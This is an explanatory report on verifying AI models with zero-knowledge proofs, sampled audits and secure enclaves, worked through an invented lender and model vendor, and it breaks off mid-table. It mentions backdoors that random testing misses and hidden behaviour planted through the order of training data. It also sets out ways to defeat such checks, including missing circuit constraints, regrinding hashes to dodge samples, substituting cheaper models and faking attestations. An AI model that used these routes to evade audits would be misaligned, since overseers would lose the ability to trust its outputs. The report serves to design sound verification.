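With 10,000 examples and a pass mark of 7%, the model will almost certainly pass, and the auditor will rightly conclude that its error in the sampled population is below 9%. The lender will still see an error of 10.4%, even though nobody has cheated. A larger sample from the same population would not help.

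If the lender knows which groups matter, it can ask for a separate proof for each one and weight the error rates by its own mix of applicants. Each group then needs a full-sized sample, and the people in it must resemble the lender's own applicants from that group. Among the self-employed, for example, a sample of shopkeepers may be a poor guide to the error rate for delivery drivers.

Random samples also tend to miss rare faults. Tan and colleagues note that a model can do well on test data and still contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such applicant. Even if one turns up, a single extra error will hardly affect the result. A lender that worries about a specific fault has to test for it with examples chosen for that purpose, and report the result separately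 from that of the random sample.

The population can change after the test. A model that passed in March may do badly after a factory closes in June, even if its weights and the applicants' occupations stay the same. The lender can repeat the test every few months on newly completed loans. Those loans show how borrowers behaved some time ago, so the lender should also watch for early signs of change, such as a rise in first missed payments.

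## Proving a property without opening the commitment

Once the lender has drawn its audit set, the vendor runs the sealed model on it and has to prove the result. To do that, the vendor first rewrites the model and the test as a circuit, which is a set of equations between whole numbers.

### Turning a computation into equations

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lay out a circuit as a grid of whole numbers. The prover fills the grid with the inputs, the weights and every intermediate result. The verifier never sees these numbers but knows the rules that they have to obey:

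- Two given cells hold the same number.
- The cells in a row satisfy an equation, such as z = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.
- Some cells in a row match an entry in a public list, called a lookup table.

These rules are enough to count a model's errors. Let d be the invented model's decision on a borrower and y the outcome, each 0 or 1. Then

e = d + y − 2dy

is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the pass mark is 13% of 2,000 borrowers, or 260 errors. The circuit adds up the 2,000 values of e to get a total E, and requires 260 − E to be in a table of the numbers from 0 to 260. With 211 errors the result is 49, which is in the table. With 300 errors it is −40, which is not. The verifier learns that the number is in the table but not which number it is.

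The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a large prime, often one with about 77 digits. With the prime 23, for instance, 20 + 5 = 2, and −4 is the same as 19. A credit model needs 7 divided by 2 to be 3.5, but in this field it is 15, because 2 × 15 = 30, which wraps around to 7.

Circuits therefore use fixed-point numbers, which are fractions multiplied by a scale factor and rounded. With a scale factor of 1,000, 0.25 becomes 250 and 0.5 becomes 500. Their product is 125,000, which the circuit has to divide by 1,000 to get 125, representing 0.125. The circuit has to divide and round like this after almost every multiplication.

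The circuit does not carry out the division. The prover supplies the answer, and the circuit checks it. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover also supplies a remainder r such that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with r from 0 to below 2c

For a = 7 and c = 2, this becomes 16 = 4b + r. The answer b = 4 works, with r = 0. An answer of 3 would need r = 4, which is too large, and an answer of 5 would need r = −4.

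The simpler equation a = cb + r, with r below c, would round 3.5 down to 3. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues found that rounding down lowered the accuracy of three image-recognition networks by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Rounding down also harms training, which changes weights by tiny amounts. Suppose the scale factor is 4,096 and a weight should rise by 0.0002, or 0.82 units. Rounding down leaves the weight unchanged, however often this happens, while rounding to the nearest unit raises it by one unit.

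Lookup tables handle functions that are awkward to write as equations. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so its table contains pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). More precision requires longer tables. For one training step on one image, each doubling of the scale factor nearly doubled the proving time, from 47.5 seconds at 4,096 to 328.3 seconds at 32,768.

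### Checking numbers that the verifier cannot see

The prover commits to the grid, and the verifier tests it at random points. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use a method called sumcheck, with which a verifier can confirm the sum of a long hidden list. Suppose the list is 3, 1, 2, 5 and the prover claims that the sum is 11. The prover treats the four numbers as values of a formula at the corners of a square:

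T(x, y) = 3 − 2x − y + 5xy

Here T(0, 0) = 3, T(1, 0) = 1, T(0, 1) = 2 and T(1, 1) = 5. The two sides then proceed as follows.

1. The prover adds T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 5 + 6 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. Since 5 + 4 = 9, the prover now has to show that T(4, 0) + T(4, 1) = 9.
3. The prover sends T(4, y), which is 19y − 5. The verifier checks that −5 + 14 = 9.
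4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, and gets 19 × 3 − 5 = 52. The prover uses its polynomial commitment to prove that T(4, 3) = 52.

A prover that claimed a sum of 18 would have to send a different formula in step 1, such as the constant 9, since 9 + 9 = 18. But 9 equals 5 + x only when x = 4, and in practice the verifier picks x from about 2^255 numbers. Almost any other pick leaves the prover with a new false claim to defend, until it has to open its commitment to a wrong value.

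A list of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds, so checking is fast. Proving is slow because the prover has to process every number in the grid. (The formulas in this example give away something about the list, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random values.)

### ZkAudit

ZkAudit, which dates from 2024, proves a neural network's training one step at a time. The usual training method, gradient descent, feeds the network a small batch of examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. ZkAudit's procedure is:

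1. The trainer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training will use the examples. The root of a Merkle tree over the commitments can serve instead.
3. The trainer proves each training step, including the network's predictions, the calculation of each weight's contribution to the errors, and the adjustment.
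4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. It answers customers' audit questions with further proofs about the same data and weights.

The second step is there because a trainer who chooses the order of the examples can use that order to plant hidden behaviour, even if every example is genuine.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the method on image networks and compared them with networks trained in ordinary arithmetic:

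| Task | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | ZkAudit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 23 skin diseases | 15,557 | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Recognise 102 kinds of flower | 1,020 | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Recognise 196 kinds of car | 8,144 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

The loss was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A film recommender trained on about 900,000 ratings did as well as the ordinary version.

For the largest image network, the proof of one step on one image was about 9 kilobytes, and a verifier could check it in 10 milliseconds. For the recommender, proving a step took between 3 and 24 seconds, depending on the precision.

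The cost of an audit depends mostly on how much training it has to cover. Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59, because it required only running the finished model. A counterfactual audit of the same recommender, to determine how its recommendations would have differed under other inputs or settings, cost $8,456 because it required proving two training runs.

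Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ran the full training but estimated the cost of proving it, using a rental price of $1.286 per machine-hour. At that price, $8,456 buys about 6,600 hours, or nine months on one machine. A trainer could finish much sooner by proving different steps on different machines, since it knows the weights before and after each step.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not detect bad data. Its proof also starts from data already prepared for the network, so converting raw records into that form needs a separate proof. The invented vendor could replace every missing income with a favourable guess before committing to the data, and its proof of training would still verify.

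### Checking the result instead of repeating the training

Proving every training step would take far too long for a large model. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, another system from 2024, which needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with about 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a million steps would take 28 years.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes two ways to make step-by-step proofs more manageable. One is to "fold" the proofs of many steps into a single certificate. The other is to start with fine-tuning methods that train only a small add-on and leave the large original model unchanged. The paper also covers proving a single property of the finished model, which takes the same amount of work however long the training was.

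Three systems from 2026 avoid repeating the whole computation inside the proof. They prove quite different things, so their times are not a ranking.

| System | What the prover shows | Largest model or relevant test | Proving time | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKBoost | Training on the committed data produced the committed trees | 100 trees, 30,000 credit-card customers | 22–38 minutes | No reusable proof; 61 GB of messages |
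| PANDA | Small changes to one input cannot change the network's answer | 2.9 million weights | 4–6 minutes | 17–32 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed language model gets a stated score on the auditor's text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds (estimate) | 17–20 MiB for models of 1.1–1.5 billion weights |

**ZKBoost** is the closest to the invented vendor's needs. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, some of whom work at JPMorgan, designed it for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees. Each tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower's income is below 30,000, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. With D for the data and M for the model, the statement is:

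"I know M, D and two salts such that the published commitments fix M and D, and M = TrainXGB(D)."

The trainer builds the trees outside the proof. The circuit then passes every record down each finished tree and totals the remaining errors at each place where records end up. It adds these totals from the bottom of the tree to the top and uses them to check that no other question would have split the records better and that each correction is the right size. It can check trees in parallel, although XGBoost has to build them one after another. Dummy questions fill out the shorter branches, so the verifier can't see a tree's shape.

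Melissaris and colleagues tested ZKBoost on a public dataset on credit-card default. The proof took 22 minutes over a fast local connection and 38 over a slower one. Proving time grew in proportion to the number of trees but only slightly with the number of records. The fixed-point model's accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary XGBoost's.

The main drawback is that the verifier has to take part in the exchange and cannot use it to convince anyone else afterwards. If the hypothetical vendor ran the protocol with the data supplier, it would have to run it again for the lender, and a regulator who arrived a year later could not check either exchange. Melissaris and colleagues suggest a version with a reusable proof as future work, and expect the proof to take longer to produce.

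ZKBoost also does not cover some features of the commercial-grade software, such as its special handling of missing values. The proof concerns only one training run, but the vendor may have trained 200 models with different settings and kept the one that looked best.

**PANDA** proves that a neural network is robust near a particular input. Suppose a network approves an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 5,000. PANDA could show that it would also approve the applicant with any income from 29,000 to 31,000 and any debts from 4,800 to 5,200. In general, for an agreed input x₀ and distance ε, the prover shows that

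f_t(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every x within ε of x₀

where f_c is the network's score for the answer it gave and f_t is its score for another answer.

A network has too many possible inputs to try them all, so *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) builds on CROWN, an existing method that calculates limits on a network's output. Networks often contain S-shaped curves, and CROWN replaces each one with a straight line above it and another below it, which makes the limits easy to carry from layer to layer.

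The circuit has to check that the upper line stays above the curve over a whole interval. The gap between them can be smallest only at an end of the interval or where the line and the curve have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope in at most two places, so the circuit needs to check only four points. The search for good lines takes place outside the proof.

The largest networks had 2.9 million weights, and a verifier needed 10 to 14 seconds to check a proof. Running CROWN alone took about half a second, and hiding the weights made the prover take several hundred times longer. Zhong and colleagues timed a version of the code without the parts that make the proof zero-knowledge, and they expect those parts to increase the running time by only a small constant factor.

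PANDA covers one input at a time, which the verifier has to know, and the model's architecture is public. CROWN also fails to confirm some true claims, so a vendor without a proof for a particular applicant may still have a robust model.

**zkLLMPoT** is short for a proof of training for large language models, but the proof contains no training. The trainer commits to the weights θ, the auditor then chooses texts S, and the trainer proves that

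v = L(f_θ(S))

where L is an agreed way to score the model's output and v is the score. This is the commit-sample-prove order applied to language models. The score might measure how well the model predicts medical text, or the difference between its results on two groups of texts. The proof does not show what data the trainer used.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds and verification in under half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but is done only once. They estimated the proving times by timing separate operations on made-up numbers and adding the results according to each model's size, rather than by timing complete proofs for real models. Each proof covers one passage of 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of passages, 2,000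 of them would take between 23 and 33 hours.

The invented lender mainly wants to know how often the model is wrong, so a proof about the audit set is enough. The supplier has more reason to ask for a proof of training, since it wants to know which records went into the model. Such a proof takes 22 to 38 minutes for a model of roughly this kind, so it is now a reasonable request.

### Recording the training and checking parts of it

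The recording method in *Training Witnesses* takes much less computation than a full proof. Liu and Sharma repeat only about 1% of the steps. The trainer must record each step's result before a random draw decides whether the program will repeat that step, so the trainer cannot know which steps will be checked and be honest only on those.

Suppose a repeated step always exposes cheating. A trainer with one false step then has a 99% chance of escaping. With k false steps the chance is 0.99^k:

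| False steps | Chance of escaping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 460 | 1% |

A trainer who uses undeclared data in thousands of steps will almost certainly be caught, but one who needs to falsify only a single step probably won't be. A full proof would expose that single step except with negligible probability.

The guarantee is weaker against a change designed to leave the sketch of the weights unaltered. When the program repeats such a step, it still compares one randomly chosen weight, but if the change affects 1% of the weights, the chance of catching that step is only about 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Such changes may be hard to exploit, though. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, and their check detected every altered version they report.

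The trainer could also abandon a run and start again whenever the draw picks a false step. The verifier therefore has to register each attempt in advance and count any abandoned attempt as a failure.

The method also provides less secrecy than a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier needs the starting weights and the finished model to check the record. This isn't a problem for a developer that publishes its weights, but the invented vendor would have to find an auditor it trusts with them. However, the method works on language models with about 2 billion weights, for which a full proof of training would be infeasible.

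### How a proof can verify and still be wrong

The proof guarantees only that the hidden numbers satisfy the equations in the circuit. If the programmer left out a necessary equation, a dishonest prover can exploit the omission to prove a false claim. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (2025) explains that the verifier will accept such a proof because the numbers satisfy every equation that the circuit does contain.

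This can easily happen with the rounding equation, which was 16 = 4b + r for 7 divided by 2. If the numbers wrap around at 23 and the programmer forgets to limit r, the prover can claim that the answer is b = 5, with r = 19. The equation still holds because 20 + 19 = 39, which wraps around to 16.

Limiting r to numbers below 4 is not enough either. The prover can claim that the answer is 21, with r = 1, because 4 × 21 + 1 = 85, which also wraps around to 16. The circuit has to limit b as well. If b is at most 4, then 4b + r is at most 19, so it cannot wrap around.

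Melissaris and colleagues found such gaps in earlier published systems. In one, a prover could exploit wrap-around to reverse the result of a comparison. In a proof about decision trees, a trainer could use this to present a poor question as the best one. Their fix adds only two hidden values and three multiplications.

Most developers do not write these equations by hand. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) examines ezkl and zkml, two tools that convert ordinary models into circuits and add the range checks automatically. Range checks take time to prove, so developers have a reason to remove any that look redundant. But a check is redundant only if the remaining ones imply it, and if a step has too few constraints, the prover can fill in arbitrary values.

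A circuit's constraints can also be too strict. If the programmer limits r to below c instead of below 2c, the circuit rejects some correct answers. For 1 divided by 3, the right answer is b = 0 with r = 5, which is not below 3. An honest vendor could not then produce a proof, and the lender might wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

Automated testing can find both kinds of fault. The tool in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) checks zkVMs, which are circuits that imitate a whole processor so that people can prove the results of ordinary programs. It looks for two different results that satisfy the same equations. In the paper's example, a circuit should accept only 4 as the result for inputs of 3 and 1, but a missing constraint lets it also accept 7.

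*zkFuzz* (2025) does not cover faults in the software that compiles circuits and produces or checks proofs. One such fault, Frozen Heart, affected how programs generate random picks. A reusable proof has no live verifier to make the picks, so the prover has to derive them by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far. If the software leaves something out of the hash, the prover may be able to work out a pick in advance. In the sumcheck example, a prover who knew that the verifier would pick x = 4 could claim a sum of 18, send the constant 9, and pass the remaining checks honestly.

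Both testing tools also do not cover faults that leak the hidden data. A lender has no reason to complain about these faults and might never notice them, so the vendor should pay for its own review before it sends any proofs.

Even if the software has no flaws, a proof may apply to a slightly different model from the original. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that rounding can make a circuit's output differ from the original model's. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the results for the largest ReLU networks differed from those of ordinary CROWN by at most 0.03%, but the difference was 6.3% for a similar network with another activation function.

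A small difference matters when a score is close to the cut-off. If the invented lender approves scores of at least 0.600, a borrower who scores 0.6002 in the live model and 0.5998 in the circuit is approved in the first and rejected in the second. Using the same rounded weights in both does not fully solve this, because the live model may still round its intermediate sums differently. The vendor should run the circuit's fixed-point arithmetic in the live model too. Allen and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove that a model's calculations stayed within an agreed margin of error.

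Before relying on the vendor's proof, the invented lender should make several checks, or hire someone to make them:

1. Compare the commitment in the proof with the one the vendor registered before the lender drew the audit set.
2. Rebuild the circuit from its source code and derive the verification key from it. The key determines which circuit the proof is about, so the lender should not simply accept the vendor's copy.
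3. Recompute the public lookup tables. As Liang and colleagues point out, a prover who can choose the table can choose the function.
4. Ask an independent tester to try to prove false results with the same circuit, for instance by changing a single decision or making a sum wrap around.
5. Run the circuit's arithmetic and the live model on the same examples and count the decisions that differ. If there are 6 in 2,000, the lender should add 0.3 percentage points to the measured error rate.
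6. Install the verification software from its original publisher, look for known security faults in that version, and keep a copy with the proof.

Lenders will probably be most tempted to skip the fourth check, because it requires a specialist and the proof already verifies. But a proof also verifies when its circuit is missing a constraint, so verification cannot replace the check. If the specialist finds a gap, the vendor has to repair the circuit and prove the result again. It can keep the same commitment and audit set, since the model has not changed.

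## Checking that the sealed model is the one in use

The vendor's proof shows that its sealed model passed the test, but the lender in the example cannot yet tell whether the scores it pays for come from that model. After the audit, the vendor could replace the model with a cheaper one or update it without telling anyone. It could also keep the model and add software that changes the scores, such as a rule that adds 0.02 to every score in a slow month.

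In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways language model providers could save money. They might send requests to a smaller model when their servers are busy, store the weights with fewer bits, shorten the input, or return an old answer to a similar request. Customers can rarely tell from the answer when a provider has done this. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

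### Fixing the rule before the cases

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) considers this problem mainly for public authorities, which use software to decide whose taxes to audit or whom to search at an airport. Publishing the source code doesn't solve it, because most people cannot read the code, and tax cheats who can may learn how to avoid an audit. Even someone who understands the published code cannot tell whether the authority applied it to them.

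What Kroll and colleagues want authorities to demonstrate is "procedural regularity", meaning that they made their decisions under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently in each case. With commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, an authority can do this while keeping the rule secret. Applied to the invented lender, the method works as follows:

1. Before the first application arrives, the lender and vendor commit to the whole rule R, which consists of the weights, the code that prepares the data and the cut-off for approval.
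2. For each applicant, the lender commits to the inputs x and the result y.
3. Whoever runs the rule proves: "I know R, x, y and their salts such that the three commitments fix them and R(x) = y."
4. The applicant receives the openings of x and y, and checks that the income is correct and that the result matches the lender's letter.

If the lender committed to R only after making its decisions, it could write a rule to fit them, even if they were arbitrary. The commitment to x stops it from changing an applicant's recorded income after a complaint. A regulator can check any case later without seeing the other borrowers' files. Kroll and colleagues argue that authorities should design systems to produce such evidence from the start, because adding this ability to a finished system is much harder.

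Some rules include a random choice. A tax office may audit some returns at random, and a lender may approve a few applicants at random to learn about people it normally refuses. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same choices, so a proof can cover them.

The authority must not be able to choose the seed freely, or it could try thousands of seeds until one selected the person it wanted. If it used only a public number, such as a lottery result, people who knew the procedure could work out in advance whom it would search. It can avoid both problems by committing to a secret number and the list of cases, then combining that secret number with a public number drawn afterwards.

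Kroll and colleagues use the United States' diversity visa lottery as their main example. In 2011 the State Department cancelled a draw because a programming error had taken about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. Applicants could not have noticed the error by reading the announced rule, which was a random draw. If the department had been required to prove that the winners followed from the seed and the full list, it could not have done so.

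A consistently applied rule can still be unjust, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A lender could commit to refusing everyone from one district and prove that it did so every time. The same methods can show that a rule ignores a particular attribute, such as race in credit decisions. But a rule that ignores race can still disadvantage one group by using district or occupation, so the lender also needs to measure results, such as the gap in approval rates.

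### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference shows that an output came from a committed model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* uses such proofs to link a model's audit to its later use. The audit result and each later proof contain a hash of the weights, and the customer checks that the hashes match.

The proof doesn't show that the vendor's computers ran the sealed model when they produced the scores. The vendor could score everybody with a model that needs less computing and run the sealed one only when the lender asked for a proof. If the scores agree, the lender has lost nothing, and if they differ, the vendor cannot produce the proof. Song notes that redoing the computation afterwards takes at least as much work as doing it honestly, so a provider that has to prove everything saves no work by cheating.

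The lender also has to compare the input and score in the proof with the ones it sent and received. If the vendor's extra software added 0.02 to the score, the two scores will not match. The proof does not cover later steps at the lender, such as a manager overriding the model's score. A regulator who wants to check the final decision needs a proof about the whole rule R.

Proofs are slow, but the applicant does not have to wait for them. *Verifiable evaluations* suggests a strategy called "predict, then prove", in which the vendor returns the score immediately, saves the data that the proof requires, and makes the proof minutes or hours later. If a proof fails, though, the lender may already have paid out the loan.

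For a small credit model the delay is modest. Scaramuzza and colleagues' proof for a tiny tabular model took tens of thousands of times as long as running the model, but a model of that size might need only a tenth of a millisecond per applicant. If proving takes 50,000 times as long, each proof takes five seconds, and one machine could prove 2,000 decisions in under three hours.

### Costs for large language models

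Large language models require billions of calculations for each token, which is about three-quarters of a word. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proof times for GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, on 16 tokens of text. With 32 processor threads, a proof took 104 seconds for the smallest version, which has 124 million weights, and 526 seconds for one about six times as large.

Provers that run on graphics processors handled much larger models in the second half of 2026:

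| System | Largest model | Tokens proved per second, on one graphics processor | Proving time compared with running the model | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | About 110 | 72–94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | About 44 | 41–50 times | No |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights | 53–77 | Not published | Yes, by the company's account |

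The systems used different models, processors and text lengths, and the slowdowns of the first two are relative to different software, so the table is not a ranking.

FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic and several universities and companies. It is designed to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve needs about nine seconds of processor time for the same number.

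According to Pogorelec, committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds without a graphics processor. The developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and the program that makes the proofs isn't formally verified.

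FlashProve's proofs also leave parts of the generation process unchecked. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that by default each proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check that the provider chose tokens at random in the agreed way, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies as a proof of the shorter reply. Solberg built a competing system, but these limits do not depend on which system is faster.

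Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a provider with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Sable also requires the provider to run a whole-number version of the model. For the 32-billion-weight model, this version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. However, two related models lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Song objects that providers don't run whole-number versions, so an honest provider might be unable to prove an answer from its ordinary model. A provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number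 version to customers, if it accepts the loss of accuracy.

**Attestable** is a start-up that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. Its proofs are small, at 4 to 8 megabytes, and take less than a second to check. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the published figures by the consultancy noze, notes that the company had not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could use to repeat the tests. Attestable's figures are therefore weaker evidence than those for the other two systems, whose code is public.

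*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method than proving the whole computation, in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate results and opens only a few of them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. But the customer sees some of the weights, and the guarantee is weaker than one based on the usual cryptographic assumptions because it rests on an assumption about how well the intermediate results distinguish one model from another.

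Shortly before these results, Ansari (2026) gave a pessimistic assessment in *Beyond Training*, a feasibility study dated 10 September. Ansari checked documentation from 22 May for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found no product that offered proofs of inference. Ansari classed the technology as requiring further research, a category for methods roughly five to ten years from use, because researchers had demonstrated it only on small models and it cost far too much for the most advanced ones.

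The point about small models was out of date within two months. FlashProve does not change the count of products, since it is a prototype and Anthropic itself calls the work "intermediate progress". Cost also remains a serious obstacle. If an answer costs a provider one cent to generate, a proof that takes 41 to 94 times as long will add roughly 40 to 90 cents. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 4% to 9% to the total bill, so a provider could afford to prove a sample well before it could afford to prove every answer.

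### Running the model in a secure enclave

With an ordinary proof of inference, the vendor has to see the applicant's details to compute the score. The lender would rather not share those details. A secure enclave can hide them from the vendor, and the model's weights from the lender.

Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read an enclave's memory. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes the program and its starting configuration. This hash is called the measurement. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, containing the measurement, the version of the processor's own security software and a short field that the program can fill in. The chip maker certifies the signing key.

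The weights are usually too large to be part of the measurement, and the vendor loads them after the program starts. The attestation would then show which program was running but not which model. The two firms can connect it to com as follows:

1. The vendor gives the lender, or an auditor they both accept, the source code of the scoring program. The auditor builds the program and works out what its measurement should be.
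2. The lender sends the enclave a new random number, so that the vendor cannot reuse an old attestation.
3. The program loads the weights and salt, recomputes com, and creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
4. It puts a hash of the random number, com and the public key into the free field, and the processor signs the report.
5. The lender checks the chip maker's certificate, the signature, the measurement, the software version and the hash.
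6. The lender encrypts each applicant's details so that only this enclave can read them. The program signs each score together with a hash of the details.

The auditor has to read the code as well as measure it, because the attestation will still be valid if the program lets the vendor load other weights after step 4 or sends applicants' details to the vendor in an error log. If the model runs on a separate graphics processor, that chip needs its own attestation, which the program has to check before sending the chip any data.

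Several companies already use enclaves in this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some iPhone requests, publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log, and the phones send data only to servers whose measurements are listed. In Google's Private AI Compute, according to noze, a server receives the credentials it needs only after passing an attestation check. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a similar design in 2025, in which a separate server releases keys only to machines with the right measurement.

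Business customers cannot easily buy enclave attestation. Ansari found that none of the four companies offered it through its ordinary model service, although Google and Amazon sold some of the parts. None issued a certificate tying each output to its input, the weights and the enclave. Ansari expects attested services to be feasible within two to three years, because the obstacle is the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

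The lender still has to trust the chip maker. Song explains that attestation moves trust to the maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, clues such as timing that can reveal secrets. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted the keys that Intel's enclaves use for attestation, using a device that cost under $1,000 and sat between a server's processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing report about a program that never ran in an enclave.

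An attacker needs physical access to the machine for this, and chip makers often exclude such attacks from their promises. noze notes that NVIDIA puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the scope of the protection on its H100 processors. This exclusion matters here because the server's owner may be the company the customer is worried about. Whoever houses the enclave has physical access to it, which a vendor could use to fake an attestation and a lender could use to try to extract the weights. The two firms can reduce the risk by renting the machine from a cloud company that neither controls.

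The lender and the vendor can also combine the two methods. The enclave scores everybody quickly, and the lender asks for zero-knowledge proofs on a random sample of cases. For those cases, it gives the vendor only the fields that the model uses. A forged attestation would not help the vendor produce those proofs.

### Proving every decision, a sample or only disputes

Suppose the invented lender handles 20,000 applications a month, and the vendor scores 1% of them with a different model. The chance that 300 randomly chosen checks miss all the substituted scores is about

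0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

so the lender will find at least one with a probability of about 95%. In general, if a share s of the scores is false, k checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. For a 95% chance, the lender needs:

| Share of scores substituted | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A proof for a credit model might cost about as much as the 17 cents per example that Kang and colleagues calculated for a small image network. The three policies then compare as follows, assuming 40 disputes a month:

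| Policy | Proofs per month | Cost per month | What the lender learns if every proof verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove every decision | 20,000 | $3,400 | Every score came from the sealed model |
| Prove a random sample | 300 | $51 | A substitution rate of 1% or more is unlikely |
| Prove disputed decisions | 40 | $6.80 | The 40 disputed scores came from the sealed model |

The lender must choose the sample after it has received the scores, because a vendor that knew in advance which applicants would be checked could use the sealed model only for them. The lender must also keep the vendor's signature on each score so that the vendor cannot later deny having issued it.

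The vendor must not draw the sample either, even by a method that looks neutral, such as hashing the month's list of decisions. The vendor could make a trivial change to the list and hash it again until the sample missed every substituted score. If 1% of scores were substituted and the sample had 300 decisions, this would take only about 20 attempts on average.

A sample is also better at finding widespread changes than a few favours. If the vendor changes only 10 scores out of 20,000, perhaps for its employees' relatives, 300 checks have about a 14% chance of finding at least one. Proving every decision would find all ten, and a lender with large loans might consider that worth $3,400 a month.

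Disputes are a poor substitute for a random sample because applicants rarely complain when a model approves them by mistake. A vendor that earned a fee for each approved loan could raise scores for months before anyone asked for a proof. But a refused applicant wants to know about their own case, which a random sample may leave out. The lender should therefore pay for both the random sample and the disputed cases.

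The lender should ask for proofs of the exact scores, not just of the approvals and refusals. If a cheaper model made the same decision as the sealed one for 99% of applicants, checking decisions would detect the swap only in the remaining 1% of cases. The exact scores would probably differ for almost everyone, so checking a handful would be enough.

A provider can also sample the calculations inside a single answer. Song's system lets it run a language model in the ordinary way and then prove randomly chosen pieces of the computation. The provider derives the choice from a hash, so it could retry until the chosen pieces include no false ones, and Song sets the number of samples to allow for 2^64 attempts. The system needs 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups, to detect an answer in which at least half of the computation is false. At this setting, a provider that skipped just under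 half of the work on every answer would still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

A proof may fail for an innocent reason, such as a rounding difference or a lost file. When one fails, the lender should ask for proofs of all the month's decisions. The vendor can provide them only if it has saved every applicant's inputs and scores, so the firms need to agree before the first application that it will save them.

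### When the vendor updates the model

A new version of the model needs a new commitment. The firms can handle an update as follows:

1. The vendor seals the new version and registers its commitment before using it for any real applicant. The registered statement refers to the old commitment, lists the files that changed and gives the reason.
2. The firms decide which audits the change affects.
3. The lender draws new test records, and the vendor proves the results for the new version.
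4. The lender signs the new commitment and the date and time of the switch.
5. From then on, each score carries the new version number, and the vendor has to prove it against the new commitment.

The date of a decision has to determine which version the vendor uses in a proof. Otherwise, the vendor could search its old versions for one that happened to give the disputed score.

The audits to repeat depend on what changed:

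| Change | Relation to the old version | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
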